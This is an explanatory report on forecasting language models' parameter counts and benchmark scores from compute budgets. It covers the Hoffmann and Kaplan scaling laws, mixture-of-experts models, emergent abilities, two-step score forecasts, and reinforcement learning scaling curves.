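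A developer can shrink a model only so far. On the refit, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, because its size term alone would be too large. Sardana's team looked for signs of such a limit by training 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at the highest ratio, though they tested that ratio only on their smallest model, which had 150 million parameters. But loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicted, so the savings above are probably somewhat too high. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that formulas fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters predicted runs at other ratios poorly. The average $R^2$, where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for the Hoffmann formula and 0.50 for the Kaplan formula.

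Meta's Llama models show how large an error this can cause in a size forecast. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had 70-billion-parameter versions, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion. Compute rose 7.5 times while size stayed the same. Given the exact compute budget for the Llama 3 model, the refit would have predicted about 250 billion parameters, 3.5 times the actual number.

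### Total parameters, active parameters and distillation

The models discussed so far use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models instead use a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Mistral Small 4, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token, so only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active at a time.

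Training compute depends on the active parameters, so the $N$ in $6ND$ is 6 billion for this model. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, and the developer can raise them a good deal without using more compute per token. A forecaster can therefore infer little about the total from a budget, even if they know how much text the developer will use.

"Bigger" is ambiguous for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Mistral Large 2 used all of its 123 billion parameters for every token. Its successor has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The total rose more than fivefold, while the active count fell by two thirds.

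Distillation further weakens the link between budget and size. The developer trains a large model and then trains a smaller one to imitate it, for example on text the large one generated. Customers may only use the small model, although most of the compute went into the large one. A forecaster who divides the whole budget by $6D$ will therefore overestimate the size of the product. Estimating the compute needed to make the product from the small model's training alone will give too low a figure, because it leaves out the large model.

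### Forecasts and outcomes

The best-known forecast of a model's size came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, which sells chips. In 2021 he said that "GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters", citing conversations with OpenAI, in Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. Cerebras was then announcing a system that could support models of up to 120 trillion parameters (VentureBeat, 2021). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later contradicted Feldman's claim.

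No scaling law supported the forecast that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. OpenAI had been increasing training compute by about 100 times with each numbered generation. Under the 2020 rule, another increase of that size would have taken the model from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to about 5 trillion. Reaching 100 trillion would have required about 6,000 times GPT-3's compute under that rule, and millions of times as much under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule.

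According to The Decoder, GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI kept secret. The usual outside estimate is 1.8 trillion, which Erdil (2024) uses in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. If that estimate is right, Feldman's number was about 55 times too high. The 2020 rule would have been about three times too high, and the refit, at about 560 billion, about three times too low. The comparisons with these two rules are only rough, because neither rule distinguishes total from active parameters.

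Model sizes stopped following the earlier trend soon afterwards. The largest models had grown 1,000-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-3 and tenfold again by GPT-4, and at that rate they would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on how fast the companies served the models and what they charged. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second at \$10 per million, whereas the original GPT-4 cost \$60 per million. Erdil warned that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, but even if it were four times too low, GPT-4o would still be much smaller than GPT-4.

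Some of the shrinkage came from the one-time switch to the Hoffmann rule. Erdil attributes the rest to demand that rose faster than companies had expected, to distillation, and to long reasoning, which multiplies the tokens a model writes for each answer. He also points to training text that companies generate with models. Generating this text takes considerable compute, so companies can use more compute per training token without making the trained model larger.

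Small models also became much better. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The 2022 figure can't be right, since Chinchilla scored 67.6% that year with 70 billion parameters. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is about 18-fold rather than 140-fold, which is still too large for a forecaster to ignore.

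Erdil gave 80% odds that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave 60% odds that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that. Outsiders can't check the first forecast because the companies haven't published parameter counts. GPT-4.5, which came out in that window, appears to fit it. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output, which Lockwood takes as a sign of its size. But prices also include a profit margin, and the next flagship was priced lower.

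That model was GPT-5, released in August 2025. On the old trend, it would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining, as Transformer notes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT to use less than its predecessor. New post-training methods had made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. As an illustration, Epoch AI compares a run with \$200 million of pretraining and \$2 million of post-training to one with \$20 million and \$2 million. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage while rivals were ahead of it in coding. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this, and Epoch AI calls the exact figures uncertain, though it thinks GPT-5 very likely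 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing so fast from such a small base. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders cannot check the forecast without a reliable estimate of the model's training compute.

### What a budget can tell a forecaster

Spending has been easier to forecast than size. GPT-5's final training run shrank, but OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to a projected \$9 billion in 2025, with the savings from that run going into experiments and other work. When Epoch AI wrote about GPT-5, the compute used in the industry's largest training runs was still growing about fivefold a year, though the models with the most compute were often not the best. A forecaster can extend these trends for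 a year or two with some confidence, but can predict the compute behind any particular release with less.

At the Hoffmann exponent, if compute grew fivefold each year, the largest models would become about 2.2 times bigger each year. The consultancy Omdia estimates that parameter counts have grown about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports (2026). Omdia must have relied on estimates for the closed models, so the 5% may be well off. But the gap between the two growth rates compounds to more than 40-fold over five years, and errors of a factor of two in a few models could not close it.

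A known training budget leaves the parameter count very uncertain. The size that minimises training compute was 3.5 times Llama 3's actual size, and Mistral Large 3 has 16 times as many total parameters as active ones. A size forecast should specify total or active parameters and give a range spanning at least a factor of ten.

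## From loss to benchmark scores

A forecaster who knows the next model's loss still has to convert it into a benchmark score. Loss reflects every small gain in the probability of the right token, but most benchmarks count only whether the final answer is right. A score can therefore stay flat for a long time while the loss falls steadily, and a small error in the loss forecast can become a large error in the predicted score.

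### All-or-nothing answers

Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each token right 97% of the time will get the whole answer right $0.97^{30}$, or 40%, of the time. If a forecaster can predict per-token accuracy only to within one percentage point of 97%, the forecast score ranges from 29% (at 96% per token) to 55% (at 98%).

Loss forecasts have the same problem. If a model's average loss on the tokens of a correct answer is $\ell$ and the answer is $n$ tokens long, the model writes the whole answer with probability

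$$e^{-n\ell}.$$

On 30-token answers, an error of 0.01 nats per token changes a 40% score to 30% or 54%. This assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A model that always picks the most likely token usually scores higher.

The table follows an invented model family whose loss on answer tokens halves with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Loss per answer token | Probability of each right token | Score on 3-token answers | Score on 30-token answers |
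|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 9% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 86% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 93% | 47% |

The loss falls by the same fraction at every step, and the score on short answers climbs steadily from the start. On long answers, the first two models would almost certainly score zero on a thousand-question test, and the third would get two or three questions right. Then the score rises from 5% to 47% over two steps. A forecaster with only the first three long-answer scores would have almost nothing to fit a curve to, although the loss on the same answers was already falling at a constant rate.

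Even a perfect forecast of the average loss doesn't determine the benchmark score, because questions differ in difficulty. A model with a loss of 0.1 per token on every question scores 5% on 30-token answers. If its loss is instead 0.01 on half the questions and 0.19 on the other half, the average is still 0.1 but the score is 37%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases of scores jumping like this. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they conclude that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is among their cases. On one set of short sums, its scores rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and 13 billion parameters, while those of Google's LaMDA did so at about $10^{23}$ FLOP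 and 68 billion parameters.

Their best example for a forecaster is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model at a similar size. Google's PaLM later did well on the test without that change, after its training compute was increased from about $3 \times 10^{23}$ to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A forecast that extended GPT-3's flat scores or relied on its developers' explanation would have been wrong.

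However, the size at which an ability appears varies between models. In Wei and colleagues' list, scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark, rise clearly above guessing at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 70 billion for Chinchilla, which was trained on far more text. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only very large models and to harm those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

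Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a model gets one digit of a long sum wrong, exact-match scoring gives it no credit. They gave credit for partly correct answers instead, as Quanta Magazine explained, and found that larger models got steadily more of the digits right.

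Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and on six of their tasks the loss on correct answers was already improving at model sizes where the scores were flat. But they doubted that this was the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option and doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. The smooth improvement in loss also didn't show at what size the scores would start to rise.

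Schaeffer's side is right about long answers. The invented models above produce a sharp jump even though nothing about them changes suddenly, so a jump in an exact-match score is poor evidence that a model has changed qualitatively. Some jumps may also look sudden only because nobody trained a model in between. The two PaLM models were about ten times apart in compute, so scores could have risen gradually between them.

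But changing the metric doesn't help a forecaster who needs the all-or-nothing score. For example, an invoice total is wrong if even one digit is wrong. Changing the metric also doesn't smooth every curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs stayed abrupt. Wei and colleagues' claim therefore still holds in part, because small models' scores can give no warning of a large model's score. But the reply is also partly right, since another measurement on the same small models, such as the loss on correct answers, sometimes can.

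### Why wrong answers matter

The 2023 reply's argument was harder to apply to multiple-choice tests, because they have no long answers in which errors can compound. Its three authors returned to the problem with other researchers in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which traces the calculation from loss to score step by step to find where the predictability disappears.

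Suppose a small model is given a question with four options. It assigns a probability of 0.12 to the correct answer, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 to the wrong ones, and the rest to text that isn't among the options. The usual scoring program ignores that text and rescales the four numbers to add up to one, which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct answer has the highest share, so the model gets the point.

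A larger model assigns a probability of 0.16 to the correct answer and 0.20, 0.03 and 0.01 to the wrong ones. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.12 nats to 1.83, as a scaling law would predict. After rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1, the correct answer still has 0.4, but one wrong answer now has 0.5, so the model gets the question wrong. The score, unlike the loss on the correct answer, depends on how the model divides the remaining probability.

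Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often this matters, using five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. When they rescaled that probability relative to the available options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40% of questions. The correlations dropped further when they scored answers as right or wrong.

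The Brier score takes into account the model's confidence, not just whether its answer is right. Using it did little to restore the lost correlation, because it too depends on the wrong options. This limits the 2023 argument, since a smoother metric is not enough to make a multiple-choice result predictable.

In principle, a forecaster could predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some support for this, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But among models that gave the right option the same probability, the probabilities of wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether forecasters could extrapolate these probabilities accurately.

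They also argue that these fluctuations don't average out across a benchmark. This is true in the narrow sense that the score can't be calculated from average probabilities, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of the two was competing with the correct answer. But their main measurements concern single questions, where a model scores either zero or one, so a weak correlation with compute is expected. Over thousands of questions, many of the changes between right and wrong answers cancel out. A forecaster can then fit a curve from loss to the benchmark's overall score without predicting any single answer, though the curve may not hold for larger models.

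### Forecasting in two steps

Meta took this approach when it forecast Llama 3's ARC-Challenge score. It predicted the model's loss on the correct answers from training compute, then converted the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues extended the method to eight benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They tested it on two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

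Their ladder had 16 small models, four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text. Training all of them took $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models. For each benchmark, they fitted the Hoffmann formula to the loss on correct answers, which they measured per byte of answer. They then fitted the curve

$$\text{Accuracy}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b,$$

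where $L$ is that loss, $b$ is roughly the score from guessing, $a$ is the distance from there to the top, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint and $k$ sets the steepness. They used about 1,400 snapshots saved during the training of the small models, and added an artificial point at which zero loss gives a perfect score.

The table gives the errors as a percentage of the true value.

| Benchmark | Loss, 7 billion parameters | Score, 7 billion parameters | Score, 13 billion parameters |
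|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecast scores were within two points of the actual ones. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. ARC-Challenge, the benchmark Meta had chosen, had the largest error.

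Errors in the loss and the score aren't proportional. On CommonsenseQA, a large error in the loss came with a modest error in the score, while on OpenBookQA a small error in the loss came with a large one in the score. One reason is the shape of the curve, which makes the forecast least certain where the score improves fastest as the loss falls. For example, on an invented benchmark where guessing gives 25%, the midpoint is at a loss of 0.8, and $k$ is −8, a loss forecast that is 5% too high or too low shifts the predicted score by about 6 points at the midpoint. At a loss of 1.3, where the model is barely better than guessing, the same percentage error shifts it by less than a point.

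Noise is another reason. Bhagia and colleagues took the largest of their small models and measured how much its results varied over the last ten snapshots of training. Benchmarks with more variation in loss also had larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten benchmarks. A developer can check this variation before paying to train the large model. Some of the noise comes from small tests. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a model with a true success rate of 50% will typically score about two points above or below 50% by chance.

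The test format also affects how scores change with model size. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigns to each full answer, which works even for small models. Testers can also list the options in the prompt and ask for a letter, but models can't do this reliably until they have several billion parameters. The same questions therefore show a gradual curve in the first format and an emergent ability in the second. The good results in the table apply only to the first format.

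### Forecasting the score directly

Forecasters can also extrapolate benchmark scores directly, without first predicting the loss. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts at a problem that succeed), and its prediction for GPT-4 was accurate.

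Taking the logarithm of the success rate undoes the compounding. In the example of 30-token answers, the success rate rises sharply, but its logarithm is −30 times the loss and so changes as smoothly as the loss does. The forecaster has to choose problems that small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is minus infinity. The average logarithm also differs from the average pass rate that people quote. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

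Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied a similar idea to twelve benchmarks. They worked at Apple and trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. Their formula is

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and $C$ is training compute. For example, suppose a model scores 20% and one with ten times the compute scores 40%. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 1.61 to 0.92, a factor of 0.57. Multiplying by 0.57 again gives 0.52, or a score of 59% after the next tenfold increase, and then 74% after another.

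Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted the data, and they don't claim to know why it works. The compounding example would produce the same formula if the loss on answers fell as a power law with no floor. That may be part of the reason it works, although it can't explain the multiple-choice results.

Krajewski's team fitted the formula to models trained with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, with 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 on GSM8K (school maths problems). In a direct comparison with two versions of the two-step method, the formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and the other two missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The formula's advantage is large even if its average error is taken as 2.0. The two-step curves sometimes fitted the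 small models better but still predicted the large ones worse, which the team attributes to errors in the first step growing in the second.

This seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, who also predicted scores directly from model size and data but missed by more than 30 points on average. The length of the extrapolation probably explains part of the difference. Their two target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run on their ladder, whereas Krajewski and colleagues never went beyond 6.7 times. The two teams also used different formulas. OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation shows that a direct forecast can reach much further, but it is a single published success on selected problems. The direct formula has the better record for a model a few times larger than any the developer has trained, while the two-step method has better public evidence on ordinary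 benchmarks for long extrapolations from much smaller models.

Krajewski and colleagues' result comes with several conditions. The main formula applies to models with 20 training tokens per parameter, and a version that allows other ratios had a relative error of 6.4% on held-out runs. The fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't predict when a model scoring at chance will begin to improve. It also assumes a fixed mix of training text. When they trained on general web text alone, scores on code and maths fell to chance at every compute level they tested. They tested models straight after pretraining, before post-training, which can change scores considerably.

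### When the trend reverses

In the cases so far, larger models have done at least as well as smaller ones. On some tasks they do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. A well-known case is hindsight neglect, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Lecture slides from LMU Munich give an example in which Michael can play a game with a 91% chance of losing 900 dollars and a 9% chance of earning 5 dollars. The model has to answer whether playing was the right decision. The correct answer is no, even if he wins, because a player loses about 819 dollars on average.

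Before GPT-4, larger models did worse on this task than smaller ones. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors. Researchers call this pattern of falling and then recovering scores U-shaped scaling. One plausible explanation is that medium-sized models learn a shortcut, such as checking whether Michael won, and larger models learn to weigh the odds. A formula that allows for a bend can fit the whole curve afterwards, but forecasters can't tell where the bend will be from the models that come before it.

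Lourie and colleagues (2025) examined how common such irregular curves are. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and plotted each task's score against the model's loss on a standard text, transformed so that a predictable task would form a straight line. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were noisy, or showed no trend. The tasks and training texts were standard ones, so the set wasn't unusually difficult.

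The 39% depends on how they counted, though. The paper's main text gives no numerical cut-off for a good fit. They also count sudden jumps as failures because they don't form a straight line, although an S-shaped curve can describe some of these jumps once the rise has begun. And some tasks may have looked irregular because the models were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study of models with a narrow range of losses, but showed one in Gadre and colleagues' wider range. So the 39% measures how often one simple method worked in one set of experiments, not how many abilities are predictable in principle.

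Still, the results were sensitive to small changes in the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. When researchers measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on a collection called RedPajama appeared to improve faster than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. A curve from another experiment is therefore weak evidence about a new model, even on the same benchmark.

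### Watching the start of the run

If no single formula fits every task, a forecaster can use a program that learns from past training runs how scores change during training. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on 144 public runs, each with scores on 66 tasks recorded throughout training. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the new model gives to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

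The network's average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. The table gives both methods' errors in points for four benchmarks, along with the error from always guessing the average score in the training data.

| Benchmark | Always guessing the average | S-shaped curve | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
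| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The first column shows how easy it is to get a small error on some of these tests. Most of the models were small and had similar MMLU scores, so a forecaster who always guessed the same number would have missed by only 3.9 points. The S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, which is barely better.

The two methods had different information. Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve the true loss at the point being forecast, which a real forecaster would have to predict. They gave the network the particular model's early scores on the task, which seems to have been the greater advantage. When they removed the token probabilities and left the network only the early scores, about 90% of the improvement remained. Adding average loss to the early scores did not help, which fits the earlier example in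 which the same average loss could go with a score of either 5% or 37%.

The network also predicted the scores of unfamiliar models more accurately than the S-shaped curve did. On two other model families, with up to 12 billion parameters and in one case a different design, the curve's errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the familiar kind. The network's error didn't rise on 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training. The network also gives a range with each forecast, which was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time, close enough to be useful.

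The forecast requires data from the early part of a training run, so a developer deciding whether to spend \$100 million on a run would have to spend the first \$20 million or so to get it. The method is better suited to deciding which runs to continue. Given the first fifth of two runs, it correctly predicted which would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work when a model has to write code or a long answer.

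### Why averages are easier to forecast

Gadre and colleagues, whose data Lourie's team reused, found clearer trends when they averaged many benchmarks than when they looked at each one separately. One reason is that forecasting errors partly cancel. If forecasts miss by about 4 points on each of 16 tasks, and the misses are unrelated, the forecast of the average will typically miss by only 1 point. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the tasks share. If the loss forecast is too optimistic, the forecast scores will tend to be too high on all 16 tasks.

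Averages are also smoother because abilities appear at different model sizes. In the first table of this section, the score on 30-token answers jumps late, while the score on 3-token answers rises early and then levels off. The average of the two rises from 5% to 15%, 28%, 40%, 54% and 70%, a gain of 10 to 16 points at every step. Adding more tasks with different thresholds makes the line even smoother.

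This makes an average a good target for someone who wants to know whether the next model will be better overall. It is much less useful to the developer of the invoice checker, who needs one ability to reach a certain level. The average can rise exactly as forecast while that ability stays at zero or gets worse. To forecast that ability, the developer needs a test of it with enough questions to keep the noise down, and small models that already do better than guessing on the test. If every small model is still guessing, the loss on correct answers may show that they are improving, but it will not reliably show how large a model must be to do the job.

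## Allowing for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Hoffmann formula has no term for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so its forecast stays the same however much they improve the finished model's answers.

The size of the error depends on the task. For models pretrained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* puts the score that only the top 2% exceed after post-training at 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Models straight from pretraining were already close to that score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the maths problems.

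On four of six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to models from one period also held for models from the next, three months later. In maths, newer models kept beating it. Pretraining compute is therefore a fair guide to how well a model answers knowledge questions, but maths forecasts based on it are too low and soon out of date.

### Two more ways to spend compute

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem many times and a program marks each attempt. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard set-up in which each adjustment uses 48 maths problems with 16 attempts at each. The model therefore writes 768 solutions, each up to about 14,000 tokens long, before each adjustment. In a typical run, 64 of the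 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 adjusted the parameters.

If all 16 attempts at a problem are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from it, because no attempt is better than the others. Pretraining has to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes.

A developer can also spend more compute on each answer. The simplest way is to let the model write out more reasoning first. Another is to generate many answers to the same question and choose among them. A forecaster now needs to know the pretraining budget, the reinforcement learning budget and how much compute each answer will use. Companies rarely publish their reinforcement learning budgets, and the compute per answer varies by customer.

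### The o1 curves

OpenAI showed both effects in September 2024, when it released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US maths olympiad, against training compute in one chart and against compute spent on answering in another. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for compute, and the points in each lie close to a straight line.

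GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. It solved 93% when a trained scoring program picked the best of 1,000 answers.

When a chart plots scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Forethought, in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, warns that this looks like steady progress even though the compute required is rising exponentially. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, found that o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

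Outsiders couldn't forecast much from the charts, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. It was also unclear what kind of compute the training axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it can't be total training compute, since OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing. It probably shows reinforcement learning compute alone. The lines must also flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.

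### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, two months after the o1 charts, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than the company had hoped, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Many people concluded that scaling was over. Sutskever's talk the following month seemed to confirm this.

That same December, OpenAI announced o3, which it had trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take expert mathematicians hours, and 88% on GPQA, a set of science questions on which 70% represents PhD-level knowledge. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, matched that of the 175th best human competitor.

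According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later withdrew it, although its technical gains were consistent with the scaling laws.

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the scaling laws didn't fail. Commentators who declared the end of scaling were judging the model's value for money, whereas the laws predict its loss.

Many people who believed in scaling had used scaling-law loss curves for years to argue that larger models would be more capable and worth paying for. Someone who forecast capability from pretraining compute alone in 2023 would probably have expected too much of GPT-4.5 and too little of o3, even though the loss came out as predicted.

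### A curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, made the first large public attempt at a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Their experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). They fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $R$ is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training and $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is S-shaped.

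They chose an S-shaped curve over a power law because it gave more stable forecasts. In their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a power law fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving more of the early data out of the fit lowered the predicted ceiling to 74% of problems. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% in both cases, and the run levelled off near 65%.

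The ceiling depends on the recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but also raised the ceiling, so a developer who compares recipes by their early scores can pick the wrong one. The law covers only stable recipes, and some become unstable, as the team's original one did after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

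Khatri and colleagues extrapolated over a much shorter range than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which covered a factor of 10,000 in compute. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and checked it at 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and checked it at 45,000.

An example with invented numbers shows why a factor of two is a weak test. Suppose the true curve rises from 20% toward a ceiling of 60%, with $C_{\text{mid}} = 1{,}000$ and $B = 1$. A forecaster has the scores up to a compute of 2,000 and extends them with a straight line, as on the o1 charts.

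| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 16,000 | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| 64,000 | 59.4% | 80.0% |

The two agree exactly at the three measured points. At twice the compute they differ by 1.3 points, which random variation between runs could hide, and at 32 times the compute they differ by more than 20. Khatri and colleagues were in a better position than this forecaster, because their longest run went far enough for its curve to flatten out.

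Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, when they trained two versions of an open 14-billion-parameter model, one on maths problems and the other on maths and programming. Over the first 200 training steps, the straight line and the S-shaped curve both fitted almost perfectly, so a forecaster could not have told from those steps which to use. When the team continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute, the version trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

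Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts hold on tasks unlike the training problems, which Khatri's team mostly hadn't done. The forecasts were reliable for maths and average scores, but much less so for individual tests of coding and planning.

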